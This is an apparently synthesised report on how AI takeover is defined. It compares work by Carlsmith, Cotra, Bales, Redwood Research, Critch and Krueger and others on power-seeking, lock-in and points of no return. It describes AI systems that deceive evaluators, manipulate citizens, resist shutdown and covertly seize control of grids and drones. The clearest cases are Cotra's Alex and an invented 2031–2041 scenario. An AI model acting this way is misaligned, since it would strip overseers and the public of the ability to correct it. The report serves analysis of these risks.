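# How AI takeover is defined: who would hold power, over what, and what humanity would lose

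## What AI takeover means and how the main definitions differ

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems collectively control the long-run future, steer it toward goals of their own, and leave it unresponsive to what humans want. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have written most of the work on the subject, and they define it in different ways. The definition above is this report's own synthesis of elements that recur across the published ones.

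The definition has four parts. First, the control is over the long-run future, meaning how civilisation develops over generations, not just over a company or a weapons system. Second, AI systems hold this control collectively, whether there is one of them or many. Third, the future they shape is insensitive to human preferences, so it would not change if people came to want something different. Fourth, humanity has lost the power to decide, or help decide, what happens.

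A trading program that bankrupts a fund against its owner's wishes is an AI failure, possibly a serious one, but it meets none of these conditions. A world where AI systems wiped out humanity and carried on without it would meet all of them. A world where people live long, comfortable lives but have no say over anything that matters might also meet them all.

### Goals, misalignment and power

Accounts of takeover nearly always begin with AI systems that pursue goals. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales calls a system goal-driven when it selects actions because they promote some goal. Developers might build such systems on purpose, since an AI that can be given an objective is useful, or systems might become goal-driven during training without anyone planning it. Bales considers a referee's objection that only something that "gives a damn", in the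 philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, can have goals, and that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. He thinks this should shift people's views somewhat but doubts that it is decisive, because engineers might one day build systems that meet Haugeland's standard, and systems that have goals only in a weaker sense may still cause trouble.

A system that can do very little is harmless whatever its goals, so the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), confines his argument to systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning this model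 represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A flight-booking assistant makes plans, but it is strategically aware only if its model also covers such matters as who can switch it off and what would happen if they couldn't.

Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intended. Carlsmith reserves the word for failures that come from a problem with the system's objectives. A system that skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended is misaligned in this sense, but a translation program that garbles a sentence has only malfunctioned. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is stricter. It requires that the AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls them. A model that criminals had stolen and were directing would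 therefore not qualify.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes one way training could produce such a system. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it largely according to how human evaluators rate the results. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets a higher score by deceiving them than by being honest. Alex understands that it is a model in training and knows a lot about its trainers, and the rewards push it to look safe at all times while deceiving them when that raises its score. Magma then deploys many copies, which advance science and technology so quickly that people lose track of the details. Cotra argues that, at that point, the best strategy for most goals Alex might have ended up with is to seize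 permanent control of its own situation rather than continue giving humans roughly what they want. She says the scenario assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training scales up to systems that can do frontier research autonomously, and that safety work goes no further than basic precautions. She also thinks events are very unlikely to follow this exact course.

The turn at the end of Cotra's story depends on power. Carlsmith uses the word to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money, widely useful technology or political office. Bales adopts this usage. If power means this, it is easy to argue that seeking it would help achieve many different goals, so an AI could have reason to seek power without any desire to rule. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell insurance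 would both do better with more money, more computing hardware and a smaller chance of being shut down. Further gains would usually help them achieve more of their goals, so there is no obvious point at which either system would stop.

Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A capable power-seeking system would be working against the people trying to contain it, so he treats power-seeking, rather than AI error in general, as the most salient route from unintended behaviour to catastrophe. Leonard Dung extends this reasoning in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so misaligned systems of the relevant kind will try to do it, and that if they try before 2100 and are capable of it, humanity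 will have lost its power by then.

Bales is more doubtful. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he distrusts some of the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. For example, training might instil something like moral limits on the means a system uses. He also separates the claim that AI systems gain a great deal of power from the claim that humans lose theirs, since the word "takeover" covers both. The second claim needs its own argument, which he thinks writers on the subject have neglected.

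### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Much of the interest in takeover comes from its connection with existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction or in other ways. Bales quotes a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also covers events that leave survivors, if they permanently and drastically destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development.

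Carlsmith's argument treats takeover and existential catastrophe as separate ideas. The first three of its six premises are that people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe versions will be much harder to make than versions that merely look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, which he suggests means more than a trillion dollars of damage collectively. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and the sixth is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the fifth premise and reject the sixth. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power. He worries about disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of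 them.

A catastrophe can also happen without an AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which surveys the problems that very rapid AI progress might bring, lists AI takeover alongside engineered pathogens, drone swarms and the seizure of power by whichever humans control the most advanced AI. The paper also raises a problem for Ord's definition. If a worldwide totalitarian regime could in principle fall to a revolution but almost certainly never will, humanity technically keeps its potential but loses most of what it could have expected from the future. Any definition that requires AI control to be permanent has the same problem, since "permanent" could mean that reversal is impossible or only that it is very unlikely.

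A takeover also doesn't have to kill everyone. Redwood Research's notes estimate that, if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and literal extinction would be about 25 per cent likely. The reasoning is that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, but sparing them would take so few resources that even a slight motive might be enough. The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are weak evidence. The distinction between takeover and extinction matters more than the numbers, because someone can take takeover seriously and treat human survival as a further question.

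### Where the idea comes from

The fear that human creations might turn on their makers is much older than computing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and existential safety, finds it in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines and concluded that they would one day hold supremacy over people. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing referred to Butler and suggested that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. A year earlier, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines, and had defended conjecture as harmless if readers could tell it from established fact. According to the history,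 most thought about human-level AI remained extremely speculative until the turn of the millennium.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the scenario that many people still associate with AI takeover. A single AI system rapidly surpasses humans at every intellectual task, in a world otherwise much like today's. Its lead gives it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The system takes control to secure resources and remove anyone who could interfere, which would help it even if its final goal were as trivial as making paperclips. The scenario doesn't require the resentment or will to dominate that machines usually have in films and novels.

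Carlsmith, writing later, puts less weight on a sudden jump in ability, on self-improving systems, and on one actor dominating the world. In his argument, the combined power-seeking of many systems is enough, and the word "collectively" in the four-part definition reflects that change. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), he recalls that reading Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had left him with a very demanding standard for success, namely AI that people would happily give almost any amount of power. He came to think this was the wrong standard and replaced it with two goals. One is to avoid a bad sort of takeover by misaligned AI, and what that requires depends heavily on what counts as a takeover.

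### The definitions side by side

Few of these works give a formal definition of takeover. Cotra and Redwood Research both define it in a parenthesis, and some others define a related term instead. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), writes of "defeat" and rules out milder readings, such as AI that subtly manipulates people or leaves them less informed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with the permanent disempowerment of people who survive and may even be prosperous. *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which people create AI systems that have goals and exceed human ability at many valuable tasks. The systems' superior performance then lets them take control, either by gaining social and economic power or by devising a plan to destroy humanity.

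Other definitions do not describe takeover as an attack. Under one, AI has taken over when systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most important decisions about the future. Under another, it has taken over when systems that do not share human values govern the world. In 2024 Carlsmith offered a first pass at a broader definition, in reply to a reader's case of AIs that grow rich and win office lawfully. Under this definition, AIs have taken over if they end up with most of the power or resources and are not directly descended from human minds.

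The definitions differ on whether the AIs' goals must be misaligned, whether AI systems must actively seize power, whether the result must be permanent, and how much power must change hands.

| Definition | Operative words | Misaligned goals required? | Active seizure required? | Permanence required? | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | Yes | Yes, through power-seeking that may add up across systems | Yes | Nearly all humans lose power |
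| Consequential-decisions version | AIs with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions | Yes | No | Not stated | The most consequential decisions |
| Cotra, 2022 | "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems" | Not in these words, but her argument concerns misaligned AI | Yes | Not in these words, but her story ends in permanent control | Not stated |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" | No | Yes | Not stated | Enough to defeat all of humanity combined |
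| Shared-values version | AIs that do not share human values govern the world | Yes | No | Not stated | Government of the world |
| Carlsmith, 2024 first pass | AIs not directly descended from human minds end up with most power or resources | No | No | Not stated | Most |
| Bales, 2024 | "actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so" | Not in these words, but his argument assumes it | Yes | Not stated | Enough to disempower humanity |
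| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | "wholly disempower the humans who are trying to control them" | Yes | Yes | Not in these words | Full control |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | "seizing effectively all power" | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Effectively all |
| AI Impacts | "take control of the future" | Yes | No, accruing social and economic power is enough | Not stated | Control of the future |
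| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026 | "permanent absence of realistic means to restore it" | No | No | Yes | Meaningful influence over civilisation's direction |

### What the authors disagree about

The definitions differ most on whether takeover is something AI systems do or a condition the world ends up in. A coup happens on a particular date, but if AI systems come to make more and more of society's decisions, there may be no identifiable day when takeover happened. Bales's definition requires AI systems to seize power. He deliberately excludes a case in which AI spreads into so many activities that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape, though he agrees that this would be a form of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a voluntary handover as a real path to the same loss, with people and institutions passing consequential decisions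 to automated systems because those systems seem more capable, efficient or reliable.

Like the outcome-based definitions, the four-part definition depends on who controls the future, not on how they gained control. But it requires that AI systems steer toward goals of their own. A civilisation in which humans are no longer in charge and no AI system is pursuing any particular goal is therefore at best a borderline case.

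Definitions also differ on motive. Karnofsky leaves it out. He claims that AI could defeat humanity if it were pointed at that goal for any reason, whether people directed it or it acted on its own. Redwood Research's definition covers only AIs that no other human group controls. Carlsmith's first pass of 2024 drops the requirement of misaligned goals, so he needs an extra category, the "bad" takeover, for cases where the AIs' methods strongly violate human cooperative norms or the resulting future has very little value. Under a definition that requires only that AIs hold most of the power, a takeover could turn out rather well by ordinary human standards. Defining takeover as rule by AIs with undesirable goals makes a good takeover close to a contradiction in terms, so anyone who asks whether AI rule might be benign needs another word for it.

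Carlsmith's 2024 definition of takeover requires AIs to hold most of the power, and Redwood Research's requires them to hold effectively all of it. If humans permanently kept a fifth of the world's resources, AIs would have taken over by Carlsmith's definition but not by Redwood Research's. Neither counts brain emulations, digital minds copied from human brains, as AIs. Carlsmith leaves them out when measuring the AIs' share, while Redwood Research does not count an outcome as a takeover if digital post-humans, including emulations, hold an appreciable fraction of the power.

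Defining takeover by control of decisions instead of resources again changes which cases count. *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI as having the potential to take control of all key decisions about the course of civilisation and the fate of every individual. AI systems could in theory control these decisions while owning almost nothing, if the humans who owned the resources always followed the systems' advice.

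Most of the definitions do not address whether a takeover must be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is the most explicit on this point. It represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and adds that a low value at one moment does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People must also have no realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control would not be enough. If AI systems ruled for ten years before a human resistance overthrew them, Cotra's word "coup" would fit those ten years, as it fits many short-lived human regimes, but under Carlsmith's 2021 definition the disempowerment he is concerned with would never have occurred.

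Attempting a takeover is also different from achieving one. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith uses "takeover-seeking" for an AI or set of AIs actively trying to take over the world. He places it at the extreme end of a range of problematic behaviour that includes interfering with shut-down, resisting changes to the AI's goals and deceiving people. A system could do all of these things without coming close to controlling the future. It would then be a rogue AI system, meaning one that acts outside its authorisation, but no takeover would have happened.

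"Loss of control" causes more confusion than any other related term, because some authors use it almost interchangeably with "takeover". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* introduces AI takeover as the risk of losing control to AI systems themselves, and Carlsmith's later series of essays on alignment counts avoiding a "loss of control" scenario as part of solving the problem. In policy writing the phrase is broader and also covers small, reversible failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as "both diverse and divided", and compares its own notion with Bales's three kinds of disempowerment: AI power over people's actions, loss of the capacity to build a good life, and loss of influence over civilisation. The paper holds that humanity should keep control of the things it cares about. Its framework treats direct control over AI systems as only one way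 to do this, so people could give up that direct control without losing control in the paper's sense.

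## What it means to control the long-run future, and when control is lost for good

People can hand a task to a machine and still decide where their civilisation goes, so a definition of takeover needs to say what deciding that involves and over what period. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) uses a rough convention that the far future begins a surprisingly long time after a decision, say 100 years. Someone can settle today which broad futures stay open, though nobody directs events in detail over such a long period. The three common measures of this control are an actor's resources, the decisions it makes, and its ability to set civilisation's direction.

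### Resources, decisions and direction

Resources are the most concrete of these. They include money, land, energy, factories, computing hardware and weapons, and Carlsmith's 2024 definition of takeover depends on who ends up with most of them. An outsider could in principle add up the holdings, and in some futures the totals would closely match influence. Clarke and Whittlestone describe one where machines do so much of the work that people can no longer trade labour for income. The small group of people who own most of the capital, which includes the AI systems, would then control the future. If AI systems held the capital themselves, perhaps through companies, then by the same reasoning they would control the future.

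The share of wealth that AI systems own is a poor measure of their control if someone else can take that wealth away. Suppose AI systems own 60 per cent of the world's wealth, but human legislatures can still tax or confiscate it, and police and soldiers still obey the legislatures. An observer who looked only at resources would wrongly conclude that AI had taken over. The same observer could also miss a takeover that was on its way. If AI systems owned 10 per cent of all wealth, and their holdings grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 2 per cent, their share would pass half after about 29 years, but in the first year humans would still own about nine-tenths of everything.

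Defining control by who makes decisions covers the case of AI advisers who own nothing but whose advice the owners always follow. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) worry that humans may lose control of important decisions as AI systems begin running significant parts of the economy. But making important decisions doesn't always mean being in charge. A central bank sets interest rates for a whole country, but the legislature can rewrite its mandate. Similarly, AI systems could make most major decisions while people kept the practical ability to take that power back.

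Humans can also lose control through decisions that seem minor. Building on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Clarke and Whittlestone imagine police forces that automate their work with systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls at first, and governments spend less on training people to do the old jobs, so reversing the change soon looks unaffordable. But the systems also lower the figure by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens, and they do this more as they become more capable. Eventually they may oppose any attempt to shut them down or change their objectives, because human interference would raise reported crime again. Most of the decisions along the way are small ones, such as which complaint to file or where to send a patrol.

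By the end of that story, people have lost the ability to change civilisation's direction. That ability is the measure of control that best fits the four-part definition of takeover. Someone who can set civilisation's direction can choose among a wide range of futures and make that choice last. A large nuclear arsenal lets a state bring about one terrible future, but not choose among the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines meaningful human agency as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have that ability without approving every action or understanding every part of the infrastructure.

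The drawback is that no records show who can change civilisation's direction, and often the only way to find out is for somebody to try. Resource shares and lists of decisions are still useful, mainly as evidence of who has that ability.

### Having the ability and using it

An AI system that persuades a government to subsidise paperclip makers has influence, as an industry lobby does. If another system could turn all the world's mines, factories and power stations over to paperclips, whatever anyone else wanted, it would control the world's production even in a year when it made no paperclips.

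The two cases differ in the range of outcomes the system could bring about through its choices. For the lobbying system the range is narrow, since the world looks much the same with or without the subsidy. For the other system it includes nearly everything that human industry could produce. An observer therefore can't conclude from an uneventful year that no AI system is in control, because a system with total control might have no reason to use it yet.

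Under the four-part definition, AI systems must steer the future toward goals of their own, not just be able to. Whether an all-powerful but inactive system meets that condition depends on why it is inactive. If it is content with the present course and ready to intervene the moment people depart from it, it is steering, just as a driver on a straight road steers without turning the wheel. If it is willing to accept whatever people choose, it isn't steering toward goals that compete with theirs, although they keep their say only as long as it leaves them alone. Whether people in that position count as disempowered is a separate question, which concerns power over people and not just the power to bring things about.

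### Prepotent AI

A definition can also leave goals out altogether and look only at effects. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, take this approach with a concept they call prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- **Impact.** The transformation is at least as significant as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
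- **Unstoppability.** No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed that they should.

The clause about agreement means that a prepotent technology would continue even if everyone resolved to stop it. This excludes technologies that continue only because people fail to cooperate. The fossil fuel industry, for example, is not unstoppable in this sense. People have found it very hard to cut their use of fossil fuels, but the burning would stop if they all resolved to stop tomorrow.

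Humanity could lose control of the long-run future to an AI that doesn't want anything. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They look for capabilities narrower than superintelligence that might be enough to make a system unstoppable, partly because Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume something close to a rational agent. One is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers, which might let a system expand its activities the way human industry expanded at the expense of other animals. Another is skill at manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. A third is the ability to replicate and consume the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene. They compare a system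 with this third ability to a virus, which can kill a large organism by overwhelming or getting around its immune system, without being more intelligent than the organism.

Some prepotent technologies would therefore not produce a takeover. If self-copying machines stripped the planet without aiming at anything, humanity would have lost its future, but no AI would be steering events toward its own goals. Critch and Krueger also specify that altering the nature of the impact does not count as stopping it, and that people might still be able to direct a prepotent system's effects after it is deployed. For example, an automated industry that nobody can halt but that builds whatever people vote for could satisfy both conditions for prepotence while voters still set much of civilisation's direction.

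The reverse case is harder to construct but seems possible. AI rulers who froze technology and land use in their present state would still decide the long-run future, though they would arguably not transform the habitat at all.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if it would leave the Earth in a condition that humans could not survive, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. They expect that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would most likely make the Earth unsurvivable. Humans need a particular atmosphere, temperature range and food supply, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars, so many large changes to the planet would kill people as a side effect. They leave open how much care it would take to build a prepotent technology that humans could survive.

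They also mention, but mostly set aside, a case in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every step. If control means ability alone, those people were in control until the last of them died. This strange result suggests that a definition should consider what people could realistically bring themselves to do, as well as what they could do if everyone agreed.

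### Whether humanity ever had control

To say that humanity might lose control of the future implies that it has some control now. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people would have got the future they wanted even without AI: "our default future was never going to be aligned". He assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise by a factor of more than 50 in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very different from ours. If change accelerates enough, some of them will live alongside us, in conflict with us and more powerful than we are.

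Hanson compares this with the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone, and finds three main differences. In the AI scenario, the successors are machines instead of biological descendants. The change also happens much faster, which he considers implausible. Finally, a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of the people it has made obsolete. But he doesn't think those people would be very secure among human descendants either, since they could not be sure of living off their investments in peace. In a companion essay, Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson compares AIs to both labourers and machines, and argues that most fears about them are fears of losing "at familiar games of economic and political power".

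A related objection comes from history. Clarke and Whittlestone think competition has largely determined the future so far, and deliberate attempts to shape it have mattered less. Farming societies could feed larger populations, and they gradually displaced and killed off the hunter-gatherer societies that didn't take up farming. States that failed to industrialise after the first Industrial Revolution quickly fell behind. Japan largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, then readopted them after 1853 to resist Western colonisation, even though this went against its elite's values. *The Choice Transition* similarly says that people in the 1870s were probably not hoping for a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change.

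If Hanson's assumptions hold, people alive today cannot determine the values of later generations, but a definition of takeover doesn't have to count this as humanity losing control. If "humanity" means whoever is alive at the time, a future society with values we would dislike could still control its own direction, provided its members could argue, change their minds and act on their conclusions.

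Hanson could reply that AI systems are another kind of descendant. He asks in passing whether it can matter so much that they come from "metal and math" rather than from sex and parenting. One answer is that human biology biases human values in certain directions, however much culture changes, and AI systems need not share those biases. Hanson acknowledges that his readers mostly take this view, but he thinks they can't explain much about why. The concept of control can't settle the disagreement, which is about who belongs to the group that is supposed to have control. The four-part definition treats AI systems as separate from humanity, which is one of the positions in dispute.

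The historical objection needs a different reply. Whittlestone and Clarke observe that humans' attempts to shape the world are currently "the only goal-directed process influencing the future", and that automated decision-making could change this. Taken literally, the claim is too strong because animals also have goals, but they don't set out to change the direction of civilisation. Competition and cultural drift do change it, but neither has an aim. States and companies have aims, but people have been making their decisions. Capable AI systems with goals of their own would be a second deliberate influence on the future. Unlike market pressures, they could anticipate and resist attempts to correct the course.

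The record of deliberate influence is also better than the objection suggests. By Clarke and Whittlestone's own account, Japan's samurai-dominated order lasted for over 200 years with firearms largely absent, more than twice the 100 years they suggest as the start of the far future. The case is usually told as a story about the limits of choice, but Japan's rulers got their way for as long as outside competition was weak, which looks like partial control. *The Choice Transition* gives the moon landings and the eradication of smallpox as examples of grand projects that people conceived and then carried out.

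None of this shows that human influence is large, since it could be the only deliberate influence and still be weak. But losing even a small influence would matter. A town that can't stop its river from flooding can still decide where to build its houses, and its residents would be worse off if someone took that decision away.

Humanity could also lose the chance to gain influence it has never had, which would be a larger but more speculative loss. According to Clarke and Whittlestone, AI might help people cooperate, for example by making credible commitments easier, and so free them from some of the competitive pressure that has shaped the past, or it might destroy whatever potential humanity has to gain control. *The Choice Transition* gives some support to the more hopeful possibility, because it treats the barriers to choosing between long-run futures as matters of degree. On this view,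 a takeover would deprive people of both the modest influence they have now and their chance of gaining more.

So the objection holds against any definition which implies that humanity now controls the long-run future, if control means getting what it wants. It fails against a definition in which AI systems acquire a degree of control that nobody has had before and people lose the partial influence they had. The possibility that human control might turn out badly doesn't count against either definition, because how much freedom people have to choose the future is a separate question from how good that future is. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that more human control over the future would not necessarily make it more desirable, since that depends on whose values become influential.

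### Temporary rule and the point of no return

AI systems that ruled for ten years before people overthrew them would have controlled the long-run future only if they had done something that later generations couldn't undo, such as killing most of the population or sending copies of themselves to other star systems. A short period of AI rule can have permanent effects, so its length is a poor guide to whether a takeover in the full sense has happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws a similar distinction for the collapse of civilisation, which could last for centuries and still be recoverable.

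The chance to prevent a takeover can disappear long before any AI holds power. Daniel Kokotajlo applies this point to career planning in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). People who want to reduce the risks from AI may choose work that takes years to have an effect, so they need to know how long they have. Kokotajlo argues that the relevant deadline is the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, which he calls the point of no return. He quotes Toby Ord making a similar point about existential risks in general, that the important time is when someone can still act rather than when the catastrophe arrives.

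Kokotajlo gives three examples in which the deadline passes early. In the first, developers still have a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other groups will soon build and release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. The conquest might take years, but its outcome is already settled. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no company or government will take the risk seriously.

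In the economic example, people could presumably still switch the systems off if they all agreed to, so the technology would not be unstoppable, and therefore not prepotent, under Critch and Krueger's definition. But Kokotajlo argues that the people who see the danger have no way to bring about that agreement. His point of no return depends on which group is trying to act and what politics will allow, so it can come years before even a united humanity would be unable to stop the systems.

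Any date given for the point of no return is also a forecast, and it could be wrong. After the date has apparently passed, the AI systems might turn out to be benign or less capable than expected, and no takeover would follow. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun. If so, a single date is an approximation that helps with planning but doesn't mark a particular event. Passing the point of no return is therefore best understood as losing the means to prevent a takeover, which may or may not follow.

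### How AI could make a regime last

A decisive strategic advantage might let an actor conquer the world, but not necessarily keep control of it for a very long time. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of the world that persists for a very long time and resists change. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection about improving the long-run future, says that greater control over the future and less disruption could make early choices persist. It argues that such persistence is likely to begin soon.

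Clarke and Whittlestone describe two ways AI could help a powerful group keep power. The group could use AI surveillance and manipulation to identify and suppress its opponents, or it could embed its values in powerful AI systems that come to control society. Clarke and Whittlestone note that AI systems, unlike humans, can be programmed to pursue the same goals reliably over a long period. The scenario begins with human rulers, but AI systems that held power for themselves could use the same methods.

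Human regimes have weaknesses that software might avoid. Rulers age and die, and regimes are often most fragile during succession. Heirs care about different things, and officials can defect. An AI system doesn't age, and an engineer can copy it exactly, including its goals, so the same program could rule both this century and the next. Copies could also check each other for errors. Suppose five copies vote on every important decision, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given period. The chance that a majority becomes corrupted in that period is about 1 in 100,000.

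That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they share a flaw, they will all fail together, and the vote will not reveal it. Copying a program exactly also doesn't guarantee how it will behave in new circumstances. A regime that wanted to adapt would have to let its systems learn or build successors, and each change would again raise doubt about whether the new version had the same goals.

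Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to keep its goals reliably, but in the same paper they explain that nobody yet knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their designers want. The two claims are compatible if a system can hold firmly to goals that nobody chose. In that case, a group that tried to make its own values permanent might preserve something else instead, under rulers it could no longer correct.

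Lock-in can also occur without an AI takeover, for example if a human dictatorship uses obedient machines to stay in power indefinitely. And AI systems might take over without locking anything in, if they kept competing with one another and changing. People would then have lost control for good, even though no particular regime or set of values lasted.

### How to tell whether a loss is permanent

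*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a loss of control as permanent when no realistic means of regaining influence remain. The test is whether people can still revise the arrangement, regardless of who runs things day to day. People could lose that ability and still hold formal authority. For example, a parliament could go on passing laws about AI after those laws had stopped making any difference.

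The analysis separates how much influence people have from how likely they are to keep or regain it. For the second quantity it uses a conditional probability. Let F be some hazardous process, such as the steady transfer of decisions to AI systems, and let E be the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Then

Q = P(not E | F), and P(E | F) = 1 − Q.

If an analyst sets Q at 0.05, she thinks that permanent loss is 95 per cent likely once the process is under way, but her estimate does not show that the loss has occurred. Q could be high even when people have very little influence, as in a short emergency when machines run everything under a law that is sure to expire. It could also be low while people still have a lot of influence, if they are dismantling the institutions that let them change course.

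This helps clarify whether "permanent" means irreversible or only unlikely to be reversed. Whether a loss is permanent depends on what actually happens, and a low estimate of the chance of recovery only expresses uncertainty about that. The authors make a parallel point about collapse, where failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery will never come. A claim that a loss is permanent needs to include an explanation of why it couldn't be reversed later. In the police example, the explanation might be that trained officers are gone, the crime figures are unreliable, and the systems resist any change to their objectives.

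The word "realistic" still leaves room for judgement. Suppose an AI regime has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in any given year. It has about a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. People living under it have no realistic prospect of regaining their influence, but if humanity survived, it probably would regain its influence over the very long run. In a case like this, whether the prospect is realistic depends on the time horizon, which the authors say any assessment has to state.

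### One takeover, three dates

In an invented example, AI systems run the power grids, the ports and much of the AI research of several large countries by 2031. The systems conceal that their goals differ from what their developers intended. Researchers find evidence of the concealment and ask governments to remove the systems from critical work. The governments refuse, because their economies depend on the systems and they fear falling behind their rivals. The last colleges that trained human grid operators close that year. From then on, nobody who understands the danger can do much about it, so 2031 is the point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. The takeover itself has not happened yet, because people could still cut the power to the data centres and live through the blackout if everyone agreed.

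In 2034 the systems act together to change the access credentials for the grids, the data centres and the military's drones, so that human commands now take effect only when the systems allow it. The systems have seized control, and almost nobody notices. Elections take place as usual, and the systems still follow most ministers' orders, since refusing would reveal what had happened. If the systems can now also transform the planet on the scale that Critch and Krueger require, they have become prepotent. Critch and Krueger would count this as a new deployment event, even though the systems have been in use for years.

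The effects become visible in 2041, when the systems start covering farmland with power plants and data centres for their own projects. Governments order them to stop, but the systems keep building.

Under the four-part definition, AI took over in 2034, when AI systems gained control of the future and people lost the ability to change its course. Most people in this story would say 2041, because that is when they found out. But the 2034 date is right only if the loss was permanent. Suppose a few engineers had kept an old manual control room in working order, and in 2036 used it to cut the systems off and restore human command. Then the events of 2034 would have been a two-year seizure of control, and 2031 would not have been a point of no return. In 2034, nobody could have told these two histories apart without knowing about the control room and whether it still worked.

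## Who takes over: many AI systems, one rogue system, or people using AI

In the invented takeover of 2034, several AI systems acted together. The four-part definition requires AI systems to hold control collectively, but it doesn't specify what has to connect them. They might share a goal, or bargain despite having different goals. They might fail at the same time because developers trained them in similar ways, or together cause an effect that none of them aimed at. A single system can also satisfy the definition, and much of the early writing on takeover deals with that case.

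### One system with a decisive lead

A system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world without help from any other AI. Someone describing a takeover by such a system doesn't have to explain how it finds allies or why they keep their promises. After the takeover, that system's goals alone would determine what happens.

The advantage also makes it easier to predict whether the system would try. In an essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith says the decision depends on four things: how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to get it, and how much it would dislike trying and failing. He compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even then she would have to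 live abroad under a false identity. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or is afraid of getting caught.

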